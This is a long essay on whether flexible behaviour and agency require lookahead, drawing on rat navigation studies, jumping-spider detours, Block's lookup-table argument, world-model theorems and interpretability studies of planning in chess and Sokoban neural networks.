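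*What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reports that mammals, including humans, look both ways before choosing, mostly when a decision is hard because the outcomes are close in value or the rewards have changed. This is roughly when a person would stop to think. But a rat that looks both ways may only be hesitating, or trying to see better.

Recordings from the brain make Tolman's interpretation more plausible. The hippocampus, a structure important for memory, contains *place cells*, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Researchers who know which cell goes with which spot can work out the rat's position from the cells' firing. Johnson and Redish (2007) did this in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, using rats running on mazes built from T-shaped junctions. As a rat made its decision, the reconstructed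 position ran ahead of its body, first down one arm and then down the other. It ran ahead more than it ran behind, so it wasn't just random error. Johnson (2008) later reported in a dissertation that these forward sweeps accompanied the pausing and looking, and depended on the task and on the rat's experience.

Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found an even more regular pattern. The activity switched between two upcoming paths with each cycle, at 8 cycles a second, so each path came up about four times a second.

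These results are probably the closest anyone has come to watching an animal represent two options. But a choice process must also score the options, and the scores have to produce the action. *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* (Neuroscience News) reports that the switching grew stronger as the rats approached the fork but didn't appear to control directly which path they took. Damage to the hippocampus does make rats choose less accurately in a maze where the location of the food keeps changing, as Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) found in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*. But these rats may choose badly because they can't remember where the food was, not because they can't consider their options.

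A more direct challenge concerns *replay*, in which place cells fire in very fast sequences while the animal is resting or eating. Many researchers thought that replay before a choice helped the animal plan. *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this idea with four rats in a maze with eight arms. Only one arm had a large reward at any time. After a rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the reward moved without warning and the rat had to search for it. Before each choice, the rat had to wait at a port for up to 20 seconds, which gave it plenty of time to plan.

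The rats replayed the arm that had been their previous goal more than any other. While they were searching for the new reward, it accounted for about 20 per cent of their replays of other parts of the maze, compared with the 12.5 per cent we would expect by chance. Replaying it made the rats neither more nor less likely to go there. If replay were a plan, we would expect the arm that a rat was about to choose to come up often, but its extra share was small and varied from rat to rat. A lack of replay didn't explain the rats' mistakes either, since two of them replayed the arm they were about to enter more often before a mistake. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay helps to preserve memories, particularly of places where the rat has found a reward and places it hasn't visited for a while.

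*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) provides similar evidence. In a maze where one arm gave electric shocks, nearly all the replay occurred at the main reward site between trials. One rat twice replayed the shock arm and then the safe arm just before the fork. This looks very much like deliberation, although the experimenters had left the rat no choice on those trials.

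The evidence that replay serves planning is stronger in people. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more useful. After people had learned the result, replay favoured paths they had taken less often recently. Replay may therefore serve planning at one time and memory preservation at another. The rat findings don't refute Tolman, because they also concern replay during pauses, while the sweeps that Johnson and Redish recorded belong to a slower rhythm. But they do show that we can't call activity a plan merely because it represents somewhere the animal could go.

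### Two steps in the laboratory

Researchers can test whether people look ahead more than one step. For *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues had 17 people play a 201-round game. In each round, a player first chose between two symbols, which we can call A and B. A led to one coloured screen, say red, 70 per cent of the time and to a blue one otherwise, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options with different chances of winning money. These chances drifted slowly, so the players had to keep learning.

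The revealing rounds are those in which something unusual happens. Suppose a player chooses A, ends up on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. Someone who just repeats what paid off will choose A again. But the win is good news about blue, and B is the better way to get there. If the player thought that both screens were worth 0.5 and now thinks that blue is worth 0.6, the two symbols are worth

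A: (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.53

B: (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.57

A player who looks ahead should therefore switch to B. Psychologists call this way of choosing *model-based*, and repeating what paid off *model-free*.

The players used both strategies. They tended to repeat a choice that had won, but this depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen, as it should if they were using a model. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based, though people differed a good deal. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, a region that many researchers had linked to purely model-free learning. People who planned more had a stronger model-based signal there.

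In *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* (2018), Hasz and Redish adapted the game for rats and again found that a mixture best explained the choices. Their rats also paused and looked both ways. Their *Corrigendum* (2018) clarifies that the rats did this less at the first fork as they repeated the same choice, and more at the second fork only after an unexpected transition.

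But a player can pass this test without looking ahead. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated players that learn a fixed response to the events of the last round, such as "after a win on blue, choose B". A player following this rule makes the switch that is supposed to reveal planning, but never uses the odds of getting from B to blue. It needs only enough practice to learn that choosing B after a win on blue tends to win. Akam and colleagues accept that people who have had the game explained to them use a model. They worry more about animals, which need long training and so have time to learn such rules.

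Players also have little reason to plan in the original game. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won 55.7 per cent of the time and a model-free learner 55.8 per cent, while guessing at both stages won 50 per cent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found by simulation that planning brings no advantage. Planning helped in a simplified version with clearer differences between good and bad options, where the planner won 64.9 per cent of the time and the model-free learner 59.4 per cent.

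A further possibility lies between planning and habit. An animal might store how often each action has led to each later situation, and combine these stored figures with what the situations are worth to it now:

Q(a) = Σ_s M(a, s) R(s)

Here M(a, s) measures how much the animal expects to be in situation s after action a, and R(s) is the current value of that situation. Computer scientists call M a *successor representation*. If the pellets become horrible, their R falls, and so does the value of pressing. An animal could therefore pass the devaluation test by using stored predictions, as *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) points out.

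Whether this counts as lookahead depends on how much we require of a world model. The animal has a prediction for each action and scores it, but M can go out of date because it records where the animal's past behaviour has led. Suppose a rat discovers that a corridor beyond the left arm now leads to an empty box. A rat that plans step by step can use this at once when it next reaches the fork, whereas one that relies on M first has to relearn the figures for turning left. Devaluation alone doesn't test for this difference because it changes only what a result is worth, so experimenters also need to change which actions lead to which results.

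*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, a 2025 study of people with brain damage, shows another limit of the two-step game. The study also used a board game, Four-in-a-Row. In that game, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to represent value, looked fewer moves ahead and tended to overlook relevant information. This strengthens the case that an inner search helps to cause people's moves, since the damage changed both the search and the play, although overlooking information could worsen play by itself. In the two-step game, however, neither the 30 patients with this damage nor the 39 other participants showed any sign of using a model. Healthy adults can certainly plan, so a rat's failure to show planning in a game like this doesn't mean that rats can't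 plan.

### The spider on the tower

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders and have brains small enough to fit on a pinhead. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, describe an experiment in which each spider started on top of a small tower, where it could see two boxes. One held lures made from prey spiders, the other held pieces of leaf, and a raised walkway led to each. Water, which *Portia* avoids, surrounded the apparatus. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down, walk away from the lures to the start of the correct walkway, and follow it round. Once the spider had left the top of the tower, the experimenters emptied both boxes so that it couldn't steer by looking at the prey. Still, 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the wrong one.

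None of the spiders had seen the apparatus before, and each took the test once, so they can't have learned the route by trial and error. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports a similar experiment in which all 15 species of jumping spider tested did better than chance.

Other experiments suggest that *Portia* keeps some record of what it has seen. Fewer spiders attacked if a shutter hid the prey for 90 seconds and then lifted to reveal a different kind of prey. Turning the same prey to face another way made no difference. The spiders were also less likely to finish a detour if they had seen one lure at the start and found two near the end, though they didn't seem to distinguish three from four.

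Cross and colleagues conclude that there is a case for calling *Portia* a Popperian creature. The detour has an important feature of lookahead, because the spider examines the routes from the tower, where a bad one does it no harm. But the experiment doesn't show that the spider compares two imagined journeys. It could trace the right walkway by eye from the prey back to the near end, remember where that end was, and go there. It would then be using where a path leads to decide where to walk, but might still be unable to answer any other question about the scene. Godfrey-Smith's stricter standard requires an internal test of consequences, and the detour doesn't show whether the spider performs one.

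*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (2017) considers what *Portia*'s way of life suggests about its abilities. Jumping spiders have large brain regions for learning and memory compared with their relatives, and they hunt prey with very varied habits, so there is reason to expect complex abilities. This makes the Popperian reading more plausible but doesn't replace the missing experiment.

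On Dennett's scheme, creatures learn by trial and error before they learn to do the trials in their heads. *Portia* spiders can learn from their mistakes. One that tries to leap off a small island and gets pushed back will usually try swimming next. But their detours don't depend on practice, so trial-and-error learning and planning fit separate branches better than successive steps.

### Is a habit something an animal does?

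After 31 training sessions, a rat still presses a lever for a food it would no longer eat. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021) treats habits and goal-directed actions as two kinds of voluntary behaviour, and says that the rat performs a habit without having the goal in mind. If acting required lookahead, the lever press would instead be something that happens to the rat, like being carried across the cage.

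This classification doesn't settle the philosophical question, but something like it is hard to avoid. After 16 sessions, the rat presses the lever to get food. If only pressing for that reason counted as acting, the same rat would stop acting at some point in the next 15 sessions, even though its paw kept pushing the lever down in the same way.

The rats with two sessions of training are a problem for the view that a habit counts as an action because it began as a choice. That view fits a commuter who now walks to campus without thinking but presumably compared the walk with the bus ten years ago. Devaluation made no difference to these rats either, so as far as the test can show, their pressing had no earlier stage guided by foresight.

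It seems more promising to say that the animal could look ahead if it needed to. This ability can survive long training. *Predictive representations* cites evidence that rats with damage to the dorsolateral part of the striatum remain sensitive to devaluation even after overtraining, while damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial part prevents animals from adjusting to the new value. In an undamaged rat, habit may therefore override a capacity for foresight that is still there. The rats that paused again after an unexpected transition had also kept the capacity to stop and look.

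But as with the habitual walker, a capacity the rat isn't using doesn't explain why this press is something it did. The proposal also leaves out any animal that never looks ahead, and there may be many. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that even a walking spider moves its own legs, whatever it can or can't foresee. Suppose an experimenter pushes the lever down with the rat's paw. The lever moves just as it does when the rat presses out of habit, and in neither case did the rat foresee the food. Yet only the habitual press is something the rat did, so lookahead can't be what makes the difference.

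## Can a system that never looks ahead behave like one that does?

An overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever after its food turns bad, which shows that it isn't planning. A system with the right habit for every situation, including that one, would do whatever a careful planner would do, without planning anything.

### A machine with an answer for everything

The philosopher Ned Block described such a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. People often test for this capacity by having a judge converse with a hidden machine.

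Block imagines a test that lasts an hour. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have typed. The machine then works like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
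3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. The search and reply repeat until the hour is up.

The machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He rules out only some processes, including this machine's, and would call Martians intelligent even if their psychology were quite unlike ours.

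Block also extends the argument beyond conversation. He argues that senses can register only finitely many sequences of input in a given time, so a robot could store a response to each. Such a robot could behave just as the commuter does, walking to campus on dry days, taking the bus on wet ones and going back for an umbrella when the sky darkened. Internally, it would work like a thermostat with a great many rules, looking up each action without ever comparing two journeys.

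*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block considers the objection that the machine would go wrong when asked about the news, since programmers who finished last year couldn't have written a reply about this morning's events. He answers that they could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe, who wouldn't know the news either.

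### The size of the table

Suppose the commuter's situation consists of yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether the bus is running. With 20 features, a complete table needs 2²⁰ entries, about a million, which is easy to store. With 100 features, it needs 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. A machine that wrote a billion entries a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish.

Conversation has even more possibilities. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's talk contains a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. An obvious objection is therefore that his machine could not exist.

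Block answers that the double only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a view about what intelligence *is*, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute such a view. Likewise, anyone who says that choosing is nothing more than behaving like a chooser has to say that the double chooses, even if nobody could ever build one. An opponent could add that the right behaviour must come from a process that doesn't need impossibly large resources. Block thinks this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system.

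The objection works better against the worry that behavior is poor evidence of looking ahead. When a real commuter copes well with one unfamiliar morning after another, we needn't suspect that a complete table is producing the behavior.

Adlam and colleagues argue that a system that picks the best action across many circumstances must in effect have a world model, because it must represent facts such as that rain makes walking worse. But a short rule can also replace a huge table. The rule "take the bus if it is raining, otherwise walk" covers all 10³⁰ of the commuter's situations by ignoring the 99 features other than rain, and it contains no prediction about either journey.

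Short rules go wrong when features interact. Suppose a commuter takes the bus whenever it rains and ignores frost, and this has always worked. On the first morning with both rain and frost, the road ices over, the buses can't climb the hill, and the commuter is left waiting at the stop. Someone who could predict that rain would ice over a frozen road would have made other plans. Adlam and colleagues similarly argue that interpolating between old cases to handle new ones works only where the world is regular enough.

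### Who did the deliberating?

Another reply is that the double's behaviour comes from someone else's lookahead. Its table pairs wet mornings with taking the bus because a programmer worked out what a wet walk would be like. Block largely agrees. If his machine makes a clever pun, he writes, the programmers can say that their colleague Jones thought of it. He compares the machine to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. But he thinks a machine that could learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people had built it.

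This reply explains why the double seems to be less of a chooser than the commuter, but it also weakens the link between choosing and looking ahead at the time of acting. Suppose the commuter spends Sunday evening writing a table for the week and then follows it without further thought. When the commuter takes the bus on Tuesday, they are still carrying out their own decision. If a neighbour had written the table, Tuesday morning could go exactly the same way, but the neighbour would have compared the options, and the commuter would at most have decided to follow the table.

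A system can behave sensibly without looking ahead even if nobody looked ahead on its behalf. Block points out that the table of strings in his machine could logically come into existence without any programmers, in which case nobody would ever have deliberated. Natural selection is a more realistic example, since it gives Dennett's Darwinian creatures useful reflexes without foreseeing anything.

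### Good moves without search

Some real systems fall between a table and a planner. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs are good enough. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss the Go program AlphaGo's policy network, which can play at a high level without the search that normally accompanies it. They call the network "entirely reactive", yet they find it far simpler to describe it as wanting to win than to list its weights.

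Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried the same thing with chess on a large scale. They took ten million games between people and had Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches ahead, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the estimates. The network scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without working through any replies.

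In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. It can't have done this by remembering positions, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training.

The network had trouble finishing off games it was winning. It scored a move leading to checkmate in three the same as one leading to checkmate in five. It also kept no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch from one winning plan to another and complete neither. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network gave each a more than 99 per cent chance of winning. The player that earned those chess ratings therefore had a little help from a program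 that looked ahead.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three smaller networks, which together show how gradual the step from reacting to choosing can be. The first named a move, which makes it reactive, and solved 65.7 per cent of a set of puzzles. The second scored each move without representing the position it would lead to, so it had options and scores but no explicit results. It solved 83.3 per cent. With the third, the program used the rules of chess to work out the position after each move and had the network score that position, which is one step of lookahead. It solved 77.5 per cent. The researchers found that the third did worse than the second largely because the second had much more training data.

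Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, note that the strongest searchless chess network also learned by imitating a program that searches. They trained it further by having it play against itself without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, while its playing strength stayed about the same or improved slightly. The network can evidently learn something without imitating a program that looks ahead, though it started from what it had learned that way. Miłosz and colleagues also avoid calling these networks grandmasters, because that claim would have to be tested in slow games, and nobody has done so.

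A network without a separate search program may still look ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports signs of learned lookahead inside one such network.

A change of goal would distinguish the two kinds of player better than another game of chess. Suppose the new goal is to move the king to the far side of the board, whether or not the player wins. A search program can pursue it as soon as it has a new way of scoring positions. A network that has learned only the chances of winning would need new training, much as Drescher's situation-action machine needs new rules when the fruit turns out to be poisonous.

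### Working out a model from choices

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. On his view, a machine that keeps checking its surroundings can act intelligently without representing them. Two recent theorems limit this idea by showing that if an agent succeeds across enough situations, an observer could reconstruct a model of the world from the agent's choices alone.

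The first is in Richens and Everitt (2024), *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, which concerns agents that continue to choose well when their surroundings change. Suppose a commuter takes the bus whenever the barometer reads low. This works until somebody tampers with the barometer. To keep choosing well after learning of the tampering, the commuter has to know not only that low readings and rain go together, but also that the weather moves the needle and not the other way around.

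The proof finds the points at which the best choice switches. In the earlier example, the commuter prefers the bus when the chance of rain is above 0.5. Suppose we don't know the ordinary chance of rain, p, but the commuter does. We announce that with probability q we will make it rain, and otherwise leave the weather alone. The total chance of rain is then

q + (1 − q)p

We raise q until the commuter switches to the bus. If that happens at q = 0.375, the total must be 0.5 at that point, so p, the chance of rain, is 0.2. We learned this without looking at the sky or asking the commuter. By mixing many such changes, Richens and Everitt can recover which factors cause which and how likely they are.

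The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must know what has changed and do nearly as well as possible after every change in a very large set. The best action must depend on the surroundings, and the agent's action must not affect the parts of the world that its score depends on. Carrying an umbrella meets this last condition because it doesn't affect the weather, but moving a chess piece violates it. Richens and Everitt expect that they could relax this condition. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments, in which a change can leave the best choice the same.

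*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goals instead, and lets actions change the world. It assumes a world with finitely many states, in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent can see the current state and doesn't act at random. It can be given goals with up to n steps, including either-or goals. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far the agent may fall short.

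Suppose we tell a robot to try a door that sometimes sticks ten times, and to begin by stepping left or right. Stepping left means it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and stepping right means it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, stepping right is the better choice when r is 6, with a 65 per cent chance of success. When r is 7, stepping left is better, with a 62 per cent chance. A robot that always makes the better choice therefore switches from right to left when r goes from 6 to 7. From that switch alone, an observer can conclude that the door opens between about 64 and 74 per cent of the time.

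Longer goals give more exact answers. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a result with a probability of one half, the estimate recovered from a perfect agent with 51-step goals is off by at most 0.1. The same bound holds for an agent that is half as successful as it could be, if its goals have 101 steps. In a simulated world with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a good model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

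Short-sighted agents are an exception. If they must achieve every goal on the next step, they need to know only which action is most likely to work. A robot that has to get through one of two doors immediately can act optimally by always choosing the more reliable one. You can't tell from its choice whether that door opens nine times in ten or two times in ten. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent.

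Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result by showing that it still holds when the agent can't see everything, and that acting at random doesn't remove an agent's need for a model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) narrows the result by showing that an agent competent at only some goals needs an accurate model of only the parts of the world that matter for those goals. A thermostat has one goal, so it needs to model very little of the world.

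### Having a model and using it

Suppose the commuter's double has an enormous table that lists the best action for every history and every goal. The double fully satisfies the assumptions of the 2025 theorem. An observer could ask it the either-or questions, note where its answers switch, and recover an accurate model of the world. The table therefore contains a world model in the theorem's sense, even though the double only looks up entries.

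There is no contradiction here, because the theorem is about the agent's policy, and a planner and a table can have the same policy. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Someone might be able to work out the tides from a complete record of when ships left a harbour, but the record itself doesn't predict tides. In the stricter sense, a world model is a structure that the system itself can use to derive what would happen. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticises how ambiguous the term has become, and this ambiguity makes it easy to switch between the two meanings without noticing.

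Adlam and colleagues seem to infer from the theorems they cite that a network trained on a complex enough world must in effect be *employing* a causal model. The theorems show only that a successful network's policy contains the information in such a model. Their account of agency gets further support from the fact that a table of every answer would be too large for any real network to store, so the network must compute answers from something more compact. That could be a model it runs forward or a large collection of learned shortcuts.

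Richens and Everitt point out that the "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970) proves only that some best regulator of a system responds to each of the system's states in a fixed way. That response could be trivial, such as doing the same thing in every state. People often misread the theorem as showing that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it, which would give even a thermostat a world model.

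### Flexible behaviour and agency

Whether flexible behaviour requires lookahead depends on how flexible it must be and whether we mean logical or practical necessity. Lookahead isn't logically necessary, because Block's machine is possible. But a real system that must succeed at many long and varied goals, without practising each one first, can hardly do without information about what its actions lead to. A system that can safely fail and correct itself may need much less. Nobody has proved that either kind of system must run through its options before it acts, though doing so clearly helps. In a tournament held by Ruoss and colleagues, the chess program Leela Chess Zero was rated 2858 when it searched and at most 2418 when it used its networks without search.

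Whether agency requires lookahead is a separate question. Even if every flexible system looked ahead, lookahead might be only the usual way of being flexible. And if a table could produce all the same behaviour, it wouldn't follow that the table chooses. The double doesn't choose the bus on a wet morning, since it never considers walking. But getting on the bus can still be something it does, like the overtrained rat's lever press.

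## How can a real lookahead be told from one an observer reads in?

The commuter's double looks up its answer and never considers walking. Someone could insist that it does consider walking and that we have failed to describe it properly, but they could say the same about a pebble rolling down a slope. They could list the things the pebble "could" do next, such as rolling left, rolling right or stopping, and work out what each would lead to. They could then give a score of 1 to whatever physics makes the pebble do and 0 to everything else. Described like this, the pebble has several options, each with a result and a score, and it always does the one that scores best, so it seems to be a choice process. The same method would make everything else in the universe seem to be one too.

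Physicists use somewhat similar descriptions, such as that water settles where its energy is lowest, and they didn't invent energy to make water seem intelligent. But many different scores would rank the water's actual course highest, and nothing about the water makes one of them the score it is trying to improve. We could equally describe the water as trying to reach the moon and failing.

The natural answer is that the pebble's options exist only in the observer's description. The objector can reply that the same may be true of the chess program's options. The program's memory is a pattern of electric charges, and somebody has to interpret part of that pattern as a knight's move. If we can read moves into charges, the objector sees no reason why we can't also read them into a pebble's molecules.

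### Rocks and walls that compute

Hilary Putnam turned this worry into a general argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, which is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. By his argument, even a pebble implements a small chooser that works out that going left is worth 1 point and going right is worth 3, and then goes right.

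| Time | Physical state of the pebble | State of the chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | p₁ | Nothing worked out yet |
| 12:00:01 | p₂ | Left is worth 1 |
| 12:00:02 | p₃ | Left is worth 1, right is worth 3 |
| 12:00:03 | p₄ | Go right |

Each p is the complete state of the pebble, down to the last molecule. The four states differ because the pebble's surroundings are always warming it, cooling it or tugging at it. We define "left is worth 1" as p₂, and so on down the table. The laws of physics then take the pebble through the chooser's states in the right order. If the automaton returns to an earlier state, we define that state as "p₁ or p₅".

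Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in having the right pattern of inner states. If every rock has every pattern, the pattern can't be what makes something a mind. He recognised that a system's real inputs and outputs limit how we can interpret it, but thought we could still interpret its inner states much as we liked. By that reasoning, the double's table would implement a planner, because it gives the same responses as one.

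John Searle made a similar point in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He suggested that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation that took causes into account could probably exclude the wall, but that computation would still be something people assign to physical objects rather than discover in them.

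### What the rock would have done

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a program determines what would happen even in runs that never take place. The table above describes only one run. If left had been worth 5, the chooser would have gone left. The table doesn't specify which state of the pebble would count as "left is worth 5", and if we pick one, we have no reason to expect the pebble to go from there to a state we have called "go left". A genuine implementation would have made the right transitions if it had been in other states or received other inputs.

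Chalmers showed that this requirement isn't strict enough by itself. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial, and the dial happens to be at 1. We can let the other settings stand for the runs that didn't happen. For setting 2, we label successive moments "left is worth 5", "left is worth 5, right is worth 3" and "go left". If someone had turned the dial to 2, the rock would have gone through those states in order. So the rock meets the requirement for runs that never took place, even though it is only a rock with a clock and a dial.

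He therefore also required the parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the object. One part of the chooser might hold the value of going left, another the value of going right, and a third the resulting move. If each value can be any whole number from 0 to 9, there are 100 combinations, and the third part has to respond correctly to all of them. Each value must also be able to change without changing the other. Engineers build computers to work like this. Relabelling a rock can't make it work like this, because its parts would already have to affect one another in the right way.

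### A test for lookahead

Chalmers was concerned with computation in general. Applied to lookahead, his reply suggests three requirements:

- Some inner state carries information about the result of an option that the system doesn't take.
- Changing that state, while leaving everything else alone, changes the choice in the way we would expect from the information.
- The same machinery works in situations that are new to the system.

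The predicting thermostat passes. It stores 17 degrees as the result of leaving the heating off. If an engineer overwrites this with 20, the target temperature, the device leaves the heating off, and the same parts work at other room temperatures. An ordinary thermostat has no such prediction to overwrite, and neither does the double. Changing the double's entry for wet mornings would change what it does, but the entry contains only the instruction to take the bus and nothing about what the walk would be like.

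The pebble fails. Suppose it rolls right, so we gave rolling left a score of 0. If we change that score to 10, the pebble will still roll right, because we have changed only the notebook. If we look for the 0 inside the pebble instead, then under Putnam's method it corresponds to the whole pebble at a particular second, so there is no separate part we could change while leaving the rest alone.

The chip is a little harder to exclude, because its state carries information, in a loose sense, about an option it doesn't take. Someone who knew the layout of the board and the chip's position, speed and spin as it reached the third peg could work out where it would land if a nudge sent it the other way. Changing its spin may also change which way it goes. But where each side leads has no effect on the bounce. If we rearranged the lower pegs so that every chip that went right at the third peg won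 the top prize, the chip would bounce off that peg the same way as before.

The test is hard to apply properly to a person. We could tell the commuter that the path to campus now has a roof, but a large enough table could include a response to that announcement too. Researchers can read signals of possible routes from a rat's brain, but it is much harder to change what one signal represents without disturbing anything else. In an artificial neural network, they can read and overwrite every number.

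### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally searches through possible moves with the help of a neural network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It processes a position in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a given square at a given layer.

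They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on the third move, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it plays the knight's.

To find out, the researchers used *activation patching*, which copies some of a network's numbers from one run into another. They ran Leela on the real puzzle and on a slightly altered board that made Leela favour a different move, then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the real one. Copying the tenth-layer numbers for the square where the third move would land had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the first move's square and the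 one they had altered, the most influential square would typically have cut it only to about 37 per cent.

They also trained a *probe*, a simple formula for reading a fact from a network's numbers. It identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights. This comparison matters because a complicated enough probe could find chess moves in almost any rich jumble of numbers, as in Putnam's trick.

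The experiment is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions, but it doesn't satisfy the first requirement of the test. The future moves all belonged to the line that Leela chose, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compared that line with others. Cruz (2025) went further in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reporting evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

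Rejected lines are easier to see in what Sandmann and colleagues call "forgotten puzzles", positions where some middle layer of the network ranks the winning move first but the final layer ranks another move higher. They collected 8,648 of these. A probe could still read the third move of the winning line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, so Leela held information about the result of a move it was not going to play.

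The researchers then altered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. This changed Leela's priorities, not its lookahead. A second intervention, closer to what the test requires, cut the single link that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Among puzzles where the winning move was still the favourite just before the final layer and patching had shown signs of lookahead, cutting the link was enough to remove the move from first place in 29.9 per cent.

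So in some of these positions, the network's lookahead supports the winning move, but the last layer overrides it. By the definition of a choice process, the network then fails at the final step, because its lookahead doesn't determine which move it makes.

### Routes in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player moves boxes onto targets by pushing them around walls, but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of it. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by the plans when it acts.

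For each square, their probes read from the network the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. When drawn as arrows on the board, these directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate.

To see whether these plans affected behaviour, they built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. Doing this in the final layer made the player walk the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns. For routes along which it pushed a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2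 per cent compared with 31.5 per cent for random patterns.

These interventions overwrite the plan, so they show that the plan guides the network's moves, but not why the network prefers one plan to another. The evidence that it evaluates plans consists mainly of examples in which it begins to plan a route that turns out to be blocked and then replaces it.

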